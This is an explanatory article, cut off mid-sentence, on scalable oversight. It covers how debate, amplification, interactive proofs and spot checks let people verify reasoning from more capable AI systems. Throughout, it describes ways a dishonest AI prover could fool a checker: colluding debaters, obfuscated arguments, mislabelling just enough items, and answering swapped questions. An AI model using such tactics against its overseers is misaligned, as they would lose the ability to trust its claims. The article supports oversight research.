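# Can a superhuman argument be split into pieces that one person can check?

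## What does it mean for one person to check an argument piece by piece?

AI systems increasingly support their conclusions with reasoning that the people using them could not have produced. Some of this reasoning is also too long or too unfamiliar for anyone to judge as a whole. Researchers in *scalable oversight* study how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They have proposed dividing such reasoning into pieces small enough for a person to judge one at a time, then using those judgements to work out whether the conclusion holds. The proposal borrows from complexity theory, where mathematicians have studied since the 1980s how a weak checker can test the claims of a powerful but untrusted party. It also depends on facts about people, such as how often they make mistakes and how long they can concentrate.

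A person may be able to check any single step of an argument and still be unable to check the whole. A long sum is the simplest example. Suppose a machine reports the total of a million numbers. A schoolchild could do each addition, but at five seconds apiece, checking the total would take one person about 1,400 hours, and someone who makes one mistake in every ten thousand additions would make about a hundred along the way.

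An argument is *superhuman* here if no unaided person could produce it, or check it as a whole, in a reasonable time. The sum qualifies only because of its length. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, had harder cases in mind, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. They called these tasks "beyond human scale" because one person can neither perform them nor take in enough of the data to judge how well a machine performs them. Superhuman reasoning still has limits. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects to theories of oversight that assume an AI can solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, for which no efficient general method is known.

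### Pieces and the rules that join them

A *decomposition* is a tree of claims, with the main claim at the top and subclaims below it, which may have subclaims of their own. Wherever a claim is split, a rule called the *aggregator* determines how the answers to its subclaims settle it. When the sum is split into two halves, the aggregator is addition. The total is right if the totals of the two halves are right and add up to it. The subclaims that aren't split any further are the leaves of the tree, and a *leaf check* is a person's judgement of one leaf, made without reading the rest.

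Other aggregators are logical. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use the example of a long legal contract drafted by an AI system, which is acceptable only if every passage is correct. A tree for a very short contract might look like this:

- The contract matches what the two parties agreed. (*all true*)
  - Clause 1 states the agreed price.
  - Clause 2 states the agreed delivery date.
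  - Clause 3 lets the buyer cancel after a long delay. (*most true*)
    - Reader A understands the clause that way.
    - Reader B understands the clause that way.
    - Reader C understands the clause that way.

Mistakes affect the two rules very differently. Suppose the contract is in order and each judgement has an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong. With three leaves, an "all true" rule then produces a wrongful rejection 27% of the time, because one mistake is enough. A "most true" rule does so only when at least two readers are wrong, which happens about 3% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest majority answers as a safeguard for this reason, but they triple the reading and help little if all three readers share the same misunderstanding.

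### One reviewer or thousands

The phrase "checkable by one human" has a weak meaning and a strong one. In the weak sense, each of the smallest pieces can be checked by some person, and as many people as necessary do the checking. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page from a non-profit research group, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes at a computer and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes and 100 assistants of its own. Such a team might answer questions far beyond the ability of any one member. But even with only those two layers of assistants, it uses up to 10,101 work sessions, or about 2,500 hours, and no member sees the whole argument.

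In the strong sense, one person settles the whole claim by checking a few well-chosen pieces. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) showed how this could work for counting the prime numbers below some enormous limit. One AI system, Alice, states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which commits her to a figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two figures is also wrong, and a second AI system, Bob, identifies a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. They repeat this until the range holds a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

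For the sum of a million numbers, the same procedure ends after twenty halvings. The judge does about twenty additions and looks up one entry in the list.

Cross-examination reduces the judge's work further. Alice writes out every running total, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge redoes that one addition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the number of bits the judge must read in such protocols grows only with the logarithm of the size of the computation. For a computation built from a million elementary logic gates, 23 bits are enough.

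The judge can check one running total and skip the other 999,999 only because Bob could find an error in any of them and had every reason to report it. A judge who picked one at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of catching a single faulty addition.

### Where the idea came from

Training an AI system requires scoring its output, and both 2018 papers addressed tasks for which no good score is available. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Human judgement of the designs may be far from the best possible, and evidence about how they perform arrives ten years late. In their method, *iterated amplification*, a person breaks the question into subquestions (which design costs less, whom each serves badly, what could go wrong), gives these to copies of the current AI system, and combines the answers. The system then learns to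 give the combined answer directly, so the next round begins with better assistants.

The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of an AI system does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues defended this assumption by pointing out that human organisations often outperform individuals, that the copies have no office politics, and that each round needs only a slight improvement. Their experiments did not test the assumption about people, because the system learned five algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written program did all the splitting.

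In its strongest form, the assumption is that people can accomplish any cognitive task by splitting it repeatedly until each piece is small enough for one person. This is called the *factored cognition hypothesis*. In a May 2018 talk, Ought posed it as an open research question, "How decomposable is cognitive work?", and the group later ran experiments with human participants.

*Debate*, the arrangement with Alice and Bob, came from an attempt to understand amplification better. Irving and colleagues found that, in an idealised setting, it lets a limited judge settle a very large class of problems. They argued that it is promising for real judges because lying is harder than refuting a lie, a claim they could not prove.

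Overseers of AI have two reasons to care. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the more familiar one. It says that people will often be unable to judge efficiently whether a superhuman system behaved well or gave a valid justification, and that without that judgement they cannot reward the right behaviour.

The other reason is to save human time. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper, argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that this is the central use of these methods. In the cases he had in mind, a person could understand any one of an AI system's actions with enough study, but the system takes far too many actions to study each one that closely. A coding agent, for instance, submits one change after another, and reviewing each one properly requires understanding the surrounding code,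 the tests and the purpose of the change. The developer must decide how much time to spend reviewing each action, and problems too subtle to catch in that time get through. This sets a lower bar for decomposition, which succeeds if it cuts two days of review to one hour, even if the reviewer could have managed without it. The view suits Shlegeris's main concern, systems only somewhat more capable than people, better than it suits arguments that a reviewer couldn't understand in any amount of time.

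### Who splits, who points and who judges

Amplification and debate differ mainly in how they divide the work between people and machines. Another arrangement is *human team factorization*, in which people split a task among themselves and each sees only a small part. A further one is the *proof assistant*, software such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language.

| Arrangement | Who picks the pieces | Who picks which piece to check | Who judges it |
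|---|---|---|---|
| Human team factorization | The participants, each splitting the question they receive | No one: the team works through every piece | The participants |
| Iterated amplification | A human expert, or a model trained to imitate the expert | No one: every subquestion gets an answer | Copies of the AI system answer, and the expert combines the answers |
| Debate | The AI debater defending the claim | The opposing AI debater | One human judge |
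| Proof assistant | The author of the proof, human or AI | No one: the software checks every step | The software |

Debate is the only row whose entry in the third column saves the judge from covering the whole tree, and the only row in which an AI system always picks the pieces. Irving and colleagues counted it as an advantage that an AI picks the pieces, since debate can then work even where humans can't find useful subquestions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the benefit with a complex change to a software project. The two debaters narrow their disagreement to which version of a library the live system runs, and the judge can look that up without understanding the change. The same paper warns that a dishonest debater can also split an easy question into subclaims that no one can resolve.

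The proof assistant does all the leaf checks, but a person still has to judge whether the formal theorem matches the informal claim that someone wanted to establish. It may not, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*.

### Existing, finding and checking

Checking an argument piece by piece has three requirements, and meeting one does not guarantee meeting the next. First, a suitable decomposition must exist. Second, someone must be able to find it, and to find the flaw in a bad one. Third, a person must be able to carry out the checks reliably within a *time budget*, the total effort one reviewer can spend before accepting or rejecting the claim.

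A decomposition may well exist and still be too hard to produce. For example, judges might have to decide whether two sentences contradict each other in a language none of them speaks. In principle, they could build up the meaning of each sentence from the meanings of its phrases. Ought considered this example and concluded that getting the decomposition right is substantially harder than the original task. Flaws can also be hard to find. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments that reach a false conclusion through a faulty step that neither debater can locate, even though the judge might recognise the fault at once if someone pointed it out.

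Without Bob, the million-number sum passes the test of finding because it is easy to split, but it fails on the budget because there are too many additions to check. Even a short check can be too hard. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. The debaters narrow it to one inference, that if forgetful functors are unique and left adjoints are unique, then a free functor that is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor is also unique. A judge who doesn't know these terms might still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on this, and they also worried about a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time.

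A conference schedule with a double booking can pass every stage of checking. Once someone points out the clash, the organiser can confirm it by comparing two entries.

UK AISI makes similar distinctions in its outline of a safety argument for a system trained by debate. The argument needs separate support for the claims that capable, efficient debaters exist, that training will find them, and that the human judgements at the end are good enough.

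### Provers, verifiers and oracles

In complexity theory, the *prover* is the powerful, untrusted party that argues for a claim, and the *verifier* is the limited party that checks it. A protocol has *completeness* if the verifier accepts true claims that the prover defends honestly. It has *soundness* if the verifier rejects false claims, however cleverly the prover defends them. Both definitions usually allow a small chance of error.

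In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that never misreads anything. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a fallible person, which creates a trade-off between completeness (accepting correct arguments) and soundness (rejecting incorrect ones). Suppose an organiser checks 50 of a schedule's 200 requirements at random and rejects the schedule at the first apparent failure. If one requirement is violated, the organiser has a 75% chance of missing it, even with perfect reading. If the schedule meets every requirement but the organiser has a 2% chance of getting each check wrong, the chance of a wrongful rejection is about 64%. Further checks make the organiser more likely to catch a violation, but also more likely to reject a correct schedule.

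Many leaves call for judgement rather than calculation, such as whether a clause is fair or an explanation is misleading, and no one can write that judgement down as a program. Chen and colleagues therefore model the person as an *oracle*, a source of answers whose inner workings the protocol cannot use. Their verifier is an efficient algorithm that consults the oracle as rarely as possible. The oracle's answers define what counts as correct, so the model can show how few human judgements a protocol needs, but it takes their quality as given. Zhang and colleagues instead make the person the verifier, and allow that the person can be wrong.

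## What do interactive proofs guarantee for fully specified claims?

Some claims involve no human judgement. Fixed rules determine whether a program prints 17 on a given input, whether any timetable satisfies a written list of 200 constraints, and whether White can force checkmate within 60 moves from a given chess position. A large enough computer could settle each of these, so the only obstacle is the amount of work. Complexity theory has its strongest results for such claims. A checker with little time can verify the outcome of an enormous computation, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and tries to convince the checker of something false.

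Sometimes an ordinary written proof is enough. The class NP contains the claims that have a short proof that a checker can verify quickly. For example, a timetable that meets all 200 constraints proves that such a timetable exists. But if trillions of timetables meet the constraints, nobody knows how to write a short proof of the exact number.

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which the checker questions the prover, tosses coins and tolerates a small chance of error. Conversation and coin tosses are far more powerful together than alone. Without coin tosses, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole exchange in advance, so conversation would add nothing to an ordinary proof. Many complexity theorists expect that coin tosses without conversation add nothing either. The usual definition requires the checker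 to accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3. These thresholds are arbitrary, since repeating the protocol and taking the majority result makes both error probabilities as small as desired.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

The *sum-check protocol* verifies the total of a polynomial over a huge number of inputs. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, illustrates it with the polynomial f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂, where each variable is 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 7, so 8 becomes 1. The four values of f are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and they add up to 4. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 5. The first round goes like this:

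1. The checker asks for the sum over x₂ alone, with x₁ left as an unknown. The honest answer is the line 2x₁ + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4 and would expose the lie. The prover therefore sends a different line, 3x₁ + 1, whose values are 1 and 4.
2. The checker adds 1 and 4 and gets 5, as claimed.
3. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 6, say 5, and substitutes it for x₁. The prover's line gives 16, which is 2 modulo 7. The honest line would have given 11, which is 4.

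The prover must now defend a new false claim, that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) equals 2. This sum has half as many terms as the original. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at x₁ = 0. The prover would therefore have escaped detection only if the checker had picked 0, which happens one time in seven.

In the second round, the prover needs a line in x₂ whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 2 modulo 7. It might send 6x₂ + 5 instead of the true x₂ + 5. The checker picks another random number, say 3, and the prover's line gives 23, which is 2 modulo 7. No variables remain, so the checker puts x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3 into the original polynomial and gets 8, which is 1 modulo 7. The two results differ, so the checker rejects the claim.

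A prover who cheats in this way escapes about 27% of the time. In general, the chance of escape is at most m × d / p, where m is the number of variables, d is the highest power to which any variable appears, and p is the size of the number system. This bound is 2/7 in the example, which is far too high, but a larger p lowers it. A sum over 40 variables has about a trillion terms, and the protocol checks it in only 40 rounds. If no variable appears to a higher power than 1 and the checker works modulo a prime close to 2¹²⁸, the bound is about 40/2¹²⁸. The checker adds two numbers in each round and evaluates the polynomial once, at the end.

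Many problems reduce to adding up the values of a polynomial. The logical statement "x₁ or x₂" corresponds to the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which equals 1 for the three settings that make the statement true and 0 for the fourth. Its sum over all four settings is therefore the number of settings that make the statement true. The same translation works for a long list of timetable constraints, so sum-check can establish exactly how many timetables meet them.

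In 1990, Adi Shamir extended the method to statements that alternate between "there is" and "for every", adding steps to stop the polynomials from growing too complicated. This proved that IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, equals PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP, exact counting, and deciding who wins many kinds of board game.

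The prover's work can be immense. For a computation that takes T steps and S bits of memory, the prover in Shamir's protocol needs at least 2^(S × log T) steps, according to MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026). For a computation with a million steps and 1,000 bits of memory, the number of steps the prover needs is about 6,000 digits long. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum later used sum-check alone to build a protocol in which the prover does only polynomially more work than the computation itself. The checker's work in that protocol grows with the longest chain of steps that depend on one another, so the protocol suits computations that divide into many parallel parts.

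### Reading a few bits of a rewritten proof

Sum-check requires the prover and checker to exchange messages, whereas a *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, is a document that the prover writes once and the checker reads only at a few randomly chosen bits. The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues completed in the 1990s, shows that every true claim in NP has such a proof. *Approximating Satisfiable Satisfiability Problems* gives the standard form of the theorem, in which the checker reads a constant number of bits, always accepts a correct proof, and accepts a false claim at most half the time, whatever the prover has written. The number of bits is the same whether the proof is ten pages long or ten million.

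Spot checks are much less reliable at catching errors in an ordinary proof than in a PCP. The organiser who checked 50 of a schedule's 200 requirements missed the one violation 75% of the time. PCPs avoid this problem because the prover has to rewrite the proof in a code that spreads any error across the whole document.

For example, the shortest way to record the line 2x + 1 is to write down its two coefficients, but then a mistake in one of them changes only one entry. Working modulo 101, the prover could instead write down the line's value at all 101 points. Any other line agrees with this one at no more than one point, so a mistake in a coefficient changes at least 100 of the 101 entries. A dishonest prover might also write down values that lie on no line, so the checker has to test whether the document follows the code and whether the encoded proof is right.

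If each test misses a false claim at most half the time, 40 independent tests all miss it with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. This bound does not depend on the length of the proof.

The tests can be simple. *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (Håstad) constructs PCPs whose checker reads three bits and considers only whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. A correct proof passes with probability at least 1 − ε, and any proof of a false claim passes with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is any small positive number chosen in advance. These figures are close to the best possible for such a test, because random bits would pass half the time. If correct proofs always passed, anyone could find one quickly by solving a system of linear equations, which would give every problem in NP a fast algorithm.

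A correct proof occasionally fails one of Håstad's tests, so the checker can't reject at the first failure. With ε = 0.01, the checker could run 40 tests, reading 120 bits in total, and accept if at least 36 succeed. It would then reject a correct proof about once in 20,000 attempts and accept a false claim less than once in five million.

The document becomes very long in exchange. Håstad's construction uses the *long code*, which turns u bits into 2 to the power 2ᵘ bits, so five bits become about 4.3 billion. He called the code very wasteful, but u stays fixed as the proof grows, which makes the extra length acceptable in theory.

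The Unique Games Conjecture concerns tests that read only two symbols, where the first symbol leaves exactly one acceptable value for the second. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes it roughly as saying that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof written by one of its unreleased models. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) states that for any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, there is a fixed alphabet of symbols for which a correct proof can pass with probability at least 1 − ε and a false claim passes with probability at most δ. One two-symbol test can therefore reject false claims far more reliably than one of Håstad's tests, although a smaller δ requires a larger alphabet. *The Unique Games Conjecture and Some of Its Implications on Inapproximability*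 explains that the conjecture also leads to PCPs whose checker reads only two bits.

### Convinced without understanding

Suppose the checker's instructions are to read bits 81,204, 5,530,117 and 9,000,412 of a PCP and confirm that an odd number of them are 1s. A child could do this, but it doesn't show the checker why a suitable timetable exists, or even whether the proof is about timetables. The only grounds for confidence are the PCP theorem and the random choice of bits. A checker who hasn't followed the theorem's proof has to trust those who have.

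Cryptographers have defined this lack of insight precisely. A proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true if someone who had never seen the proof could generate answers with exactly the same probabilities as the ones the checker reads. In *A Zero-Knowledge PCP Theorem* (2024), Tom Gur, Jack O'Connor and Nicholas Spooner proved that every claim in NP has a PCP with this property that needs only a constant number of queries. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) uses a proof of this type for general computations. The checker's running time depends on the size of the program and its input, but only on the logarithm of the number of steps the program takes.

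The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows that people can have reason to believe a proof before they understand it. Here the reason was not an interactive proof but a formal version that the proof assistant Lean verified. A day after the release, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, told him that she found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

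A PCP also has to be fixed before the checker decides where to look. If an AI system supplied each bit on request, it could adjust its answers to whatever the checker had asked. Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali dealt with this using cryptography. The prover first sends a short fingerprint of the whole PCP, and the checker uses it to confirm that each bit revealed later belongs to that PCP. The guarantee then holds only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues note that protocols descended from this work are already widely used.

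### Two provers who disagree

Debate covers the same class of problems as interactive proofs (PSPACE), without polynomials or coin tosses. In the chess example, Alice claims that White can force checkmate within 60 moves, and Bob denies it. Alice plays White and Bob plays Black. The judge confirms that the moves were legal and looks at the final position, which requires no knowledge of chess strategy. Alice can win whatever Bob plays if her claim is true, and Bob can always prevent the checkmate if it is false.

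Irving and colleagues proved the general result by writing problems as a chain of choices. There is a first statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, until a fast algorithm judges the whole exchange. Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob the "for every" choices. Without any statements, the judge can solve only problems that have fast algorithms. One statement from Alice extends this to NP, and a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the question extends it to all of PSPACE. Irving and colleagues presented this as an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

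The judge in this version has to read the entire debate, but with cross-examination the judge doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues described cross-examination for *circuits*, networks of logic gates that each compute one bit from two others. Every computation of a fixed size can be written as a circuit. Suppose everyone knows how a circuit's gates are connected, but Alice claims that it outputs 0 and Bob claims that it outputs 1.

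1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob either accepts her list or names one gate. It can be a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or the final gate, if Alice has written a 1 there.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob named.
4. The judge reads the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs.
5. Bob wins if the value is wrong for that type of gate, or if he named the final gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

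Alice claims that a circuit with four input bits and three gates outputs 0 on the input 1, 1, 0, 1. Gate 1 computes "x₁ and x₂", gate 2 computes "x₃ and x₄", and gate 3 outputs 1 if either of the others does. The gates actually output 1, 0 and 1, so her claim is false. If she lists their values as 1, 0, 0, Bob names gate 3, which should output 1 because gate 1 does. If she lists 0, 0, 0, gate 3 is consistent with its inputs, but Bob names gate 1, which should output 1 because both its inputs are 1. Alice can move the error but can't remove it, because a list with no faulty gate would end in the true output. If her claim were true, she could list the correct values and Bob would find no faulty gate.

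### How few bits the judge can read

The *Debate Query Complexity* of a problem, a term from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide the problem correctly. Because of cross-examination, this number is at most log₂(s) + 3 for a circuit of s gates. The judge reads log₂(s) bits for the gate number that Bob gives, and 3 bits for the gate's value and its two inputs. For a circuit of 2⁴⁰ gates, about a trillion, the judge needs to read at most 43 bits.

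A shallow circuit allows an even shorter debate. Suppose the gates alternate in layers between "and" and "or", starting with an "and" gate at the output. If Alice says the output is 0, at least one of the gate's inputs must be 0, and she names it. Bob says this input is really 1. It comes from an "or" gate, so if he is right, one of that gate's inputs must be 1, and he names it. They continue down to one bit of the original input, which the judge looks up. A circuit with 40 layers can have almost 2⁴⁰ gates, but the debaters write only 40 bits and the judge reads 41. The debate becomes long when the circuit is a long chain of dependent steps. A chain of a million gates would take about a million bits, compared with 23 for cross-examination.

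Problems whose circuits would be astronomically large need an extra technique. An ordinary debate on a PSPACE problem may be long, but at the end the judge runs a fast algorithm on the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply cross-examination to that algorithm. Once the debate is over, Alice writes out every step of the judge's calculation, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. If the question is 1,000 bits long and the judge's calculation takes a billion gates, the real judge reads 33 bits.

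This leads to their main theorem, that a judge can decide a problem by reading O(log n) bits exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. Here O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of log n for a question of length n, and PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length set of hints that depends only on the length of the question. The proof that every problem such a judge can decide is in PSPACE/poly works by shortening the debate. A judge who reads so few bits can reach only a polynomial number of places in the transcript, across all possible values of those bits. The debaters can therefore skip any round the judge could never look at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length.

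A second round of compression would gain nothing. A judge who reads 43 bits may face up to 2⁴³ possible combinations of answers. Writing the judge's decision procedure as a new circuit and cross-examining it could make the total slightly larger.

The judge must read at least log n bits when the answer depends on every one of n input bits, as it does when the question is whether a list contains an odd number of 1s. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each place in light of the earlier answers, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ places across all possible sequences of answers. If an input bit is out of reach, flipping it can change the right answer without changing the verdict. For a list of a million bits the minimum is 20, and cross-examination settles the problem with 23 if each gate can test whether its two inputs differ. Randomness hardly helps, since a randomised judge who may be wrong a third of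 the time still needs at least log n − 3 bits.

A PCP checker needs only a constant number of bits because the PCP theorem counts the bits it reads from the proof but not those it reads from the claim itself. Debate Query Complexity counts every bit the judge reads, including the question and Bob's directions to the disputed gate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a claim can be verified with a number of queries that rises with the logarithm of the circuit's size. For inputs of a million bits, a problem that depends on every bit needs at least 20 queries, and the number they guarantee could be 43 or several times that. Their conclusion that verification at this size takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is, is therefore stronger than their theorems support. But proving that any particular problem in NP needs even log n + 6 queries would be a breakthrough, because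 it would imply that the problem requires circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best such bound they cite for an explicit problem is about 5n.

### What the theorems assume

The three methods protect the checker in different ways.

| | Sum-check | PCP | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A sum of 2⁴⁰ terms | A proof of any length | A circuit of 2⁴⁰ gates |
| What the checker reads | 40 short messages, then one value of the polynomial | A fixed number of bits for each of 40 tests | 43 bits |
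| Random choices | Essential | Essential | None |
| Chance of accepting a false claim | About 40/2¹²⁸ | At most 2⁻⁴⁰ | Zero, if the opponent plays perfectly |
| Whose honesty the checker relies on | No one's | No one's | One of the two debaters |

The last row shows the main weakness of debate. If Alice lies and Bob is lazy, incompetent or colluding with her, the judge reads 43 bits and accepts a false claim. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems with proper incentives to oppose each other, and that one of them must be truthful. Sum-check and PCPs guard against false claims from any prover, but they need a capable, honest prover to get a true claim accepted.

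Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Cross-examining a circuit of known size doesn't require this, since Bob can run the circuit himself and compare his values with Alice's. But perfect play in a debate over a PSPACE problem may take exponential time, and debaters with realistic limits might not find the flaw in a bad argument.

In this theory, the transcript can be any length without penalty. For a circuit of 2⁴⁰ gates, Alice writes about 137 gigabytes, and the judge must be able to look up any bit of it without effort.

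The protocol also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. A person with a 1% chance of misreading each bit would misread at least one of 43 bits about 35% of the time. If the judge misreads a single digit of Bob's gate number, they will check a different gate, where Alice's values may be correct.

These guarantees depend on an exact specification. At the end of sum-check, the checker evaluates the polynomial at a random point. At the end of cross-examination, the judge looks up what a given type of gate should do. For a timetable or a chess position, the rules determine the answer. If a gate stands for a person's opinion on whether a contract clause is fair, there is no formula to turn into a polynomial, and the proof that IP = PSPACE no longer applies.

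## What changes when the steps need human judgement?

Suppose a contract has 40 optional terms, which gives about a trillion versions. A lawyer can read any one version and decide whether it is fair, and an AI system outputs an exact count of the versions she would call fair. If fairness followed a formula, the checker could use sum-check to test that count in 40 rounds. But the checker has no formula for how the lawyer decides. The checker can only show her a version and get a yes or no, which makes her an oracle.

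A contract with two optional terms shows where sum-check fails. Let x₁ = 1 if the buyer may cancel, and x₂ = 1 if the buyer pays a deposit. The lawyer accepts every version except the one with a deposit and no right to cancel, so her answers fit the polynomial 1 − x₂ + x₁x₂. At the end of sum-check, the checker needs the polynomial's value at random numbers. If these are x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, the value is 6 modulo 7. No contract has x₁ = 5, so the lawyer can't supply this value. The checker could calculate it from her answers on the real versions, but would need all four. If she also rejected the version with both terms, the polynomial would be 1 − x₂ and the value would be 5. With 40 terms, the checker would need a trillion answers.

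### Proofs that work with any oracle

A proof system *relativizes* if its guarantees hold no matter which oracle the computation consults. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Richard Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that IP and PSPACE differ, with probability one, when the oracle's answers are random.

Debate does relativize. Alice and Bob can settle the number of fair versions the same way they settled the number of primes. Each split separates the versions that include a particular optional term from those that don't. After 40 splits, one version remains, and the lawyer reads it. The debaters only discuss real contracts, so they never consider x₁ = 5. The general proof carries over for a similar reason. It needs a judge who can evaluate the finished transcript, and it still works if the judge consults an oracle to do so.

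The main result of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* covers any AI computation that people could judge correctly by answering enough questions. A suitable debate between two AI systems reduces the number of human answers needed to a constant, however long the computation is.

UK AISI's alignment team holds that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) adopts this requirement, partly because nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have. The requirement makes sense for claims whose leaves need human judgement, but it is too strict for a timetable or a chess position, where sum-check works well.

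### When one answer decides everything

The checker's task is harder without Bob. Suppose an AI system claims that the lawyer would approve all 1,000 clauses of a contract, when she would reject clause 613. The system can imagine a lawyer who approves clause 613 but otherwise agrees with the real one, and then give an honest proof about the imaginary lawyer. The checker receives exactly the messages that would accompany a good contract, so it can detect the false claim only by asking the real lawyer about clause 613.

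If one of 1,000 clauses contains an error, a checker who asks the lawyer about 100 of them at random will miss it 90% of the time. To catch it two thirds of the time, the checker must ask about 667. Better mathematics can't reduce this number, because no calculation reveals the lawyer's opinion of a clause.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) turned this kind of reasoning into a general theorem about the random oracle model (ROM), in which the oracle's answers are random. It proved that no single-prover method can check every t-step computation with a number of oracle queries that grows more slowly than t, even when the prover and checker can send messages back and forth. Earlier work had ruled out efficient PCPs for such computations. The theorem also rules out cryptographic methods that protect the checker only against provers with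 limited resources, a possibility the earlier work had left open.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all computations, so researchers have looked for conditions under which one can work. In one approach, from *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026), the oracle attaches a digital signature to every question and answer, and the AI system proves that it used only signed answers. The checker then doesn't need to query the oracle, even if a single answer decides the outcome. This would let many auditors rely on one lawyer's work, but she would still have to judge all 1,000 clauses once.

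### Spot checks on a robust computation

The other main option is to require that no small group of answers can decide the outcome. Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. To defend a false output, the prover must then misreport more than that fraction of the answers, so random spot checks can find one of the lies.

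For example, suppose an AI system sorts 10,000 customer complaints and claims that more than half of them concern safety. A human reader would put the figure at 4,900. To support its claim, the AI system must mislabel at least 101 complaints, just over 1%. The checker picks complaints at random and asks the reader about each one. If 1% of the labels are false, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each complaint in the sample:

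| Complaints checked | Chance of missing every false label |
|---|---|
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 460 | 1% |

These figures would be the same for ten million complaints. In general, the number of checks needed is proportional to 1/ε, and about 3/ε checks reduce the chance of a miss to 5%.

The AI system's labels make the reader's work much more informative, because the reader only has to find one that is wrong. If the reader judged 300 random complaints without the labels, the estimated share would have a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, far too wide to distinguish 49% from 51%.

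The AI system must not know in advance which labels the checker will examine. Otherwise it could label those 300 honestly and the rest however it liked. Goldwasser and Kalai use a majority vote to prove a version of this for single-message proofs. If the checker's choices are predictable and cover only a small share of the votes, a cheating prover can in some cases get a false result accepted, even though the vote is robust. Their own protocol uses a secret key to hide the choices.

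The calculation also assumes that the reader is perfectly consistent. Guan and colleagues define an oracle as a fixed function, which gives the same answer to the same question every time. If the reader instead slips on 2% of complaints, a sample of 300 would produce about 6 disagreements when the labels are honest and about 9 when 1% of them are lies. Chance variation could easily hide that difference. If the AI system had to falsify 10% of the labels, there would be about 35 disagreements, and the checker could tell false labelling from honest labelling. Spot checks therefore need a robustness well above the reader's own error rate.

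### Checking the questions as well as the answers

An AI system can also cheat by giving true answers to the wrong questions. It might report that the lawyer approves "clause 613" but attach the text of a harmless clause. She would confirm the answer, so the spot check would pass. The checker must therefore confirm that each question is the one the computation requires.

This is easy if the original document determines every question, because the checker can look up clause 613. More generally, working out the questions is then a computation that needs no human judgement, so the interactive proofs for fully specified claims can check it.

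Checking is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose a reader first decides which of two meanings a clause has, and the next question is whether that meaning is fair. The checker can't tell whether the second question is the right one to ask without knowing the answer to the first, which may not be in the sample. An AI system could also invent a different set of earlier answers to justify each question.

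Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the AI system send a short checksum of the questions and answers at each level at the start. The system must then prove that everything it reveals later matches those checksums. The number of human answers the checker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels of dependent questions.

A cryptographic version avoids this extra cost:

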